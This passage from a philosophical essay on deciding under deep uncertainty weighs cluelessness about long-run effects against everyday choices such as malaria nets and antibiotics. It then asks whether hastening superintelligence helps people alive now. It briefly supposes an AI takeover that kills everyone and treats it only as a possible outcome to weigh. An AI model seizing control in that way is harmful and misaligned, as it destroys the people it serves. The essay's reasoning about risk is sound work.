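Greaves finds the same structure in decisions unrelated to AI, such as going to war, raising taxes, choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine. In each case there are good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people live with this and would consider it unhealthy to be paralysed by every such choice. Greaves suggests that it may be just as unhealthy to be paralysed by the larger ones, or that the discomfort they cause has some other source.

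DiGiovanni thinks predicting the results of everyday acts really is different from predicting an act's effects on the whole future. In everyday life we often understand how our acts produce the results we care about, and we have a record of similar acts to learn from. A doctor prescribing an antibiotic has both when predicting its effects on the patient. Nobody has that understanding or that record for an act's effects on the whole future. This applies to giving someone a malaria net as much as to signing a treaty on AI, so anyone who counts all distant effects equally faces the problem with or without superintelligence.

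A donor who ignores the distant effects of malaria nets still knows that they save children, but hastening superintelligence has uncertain effects even on people alive now, since it could cure them or kill them. Gil, who cares only about those people, can skip the dispute over whether an AI civilisation would be happy, because a takeover that killed everyone would be bad for all of them. But if his estimate of the chance of such a takeover is as vague as Ana's range for q, he may still be unable to say whether hastening superintelligence would help them.
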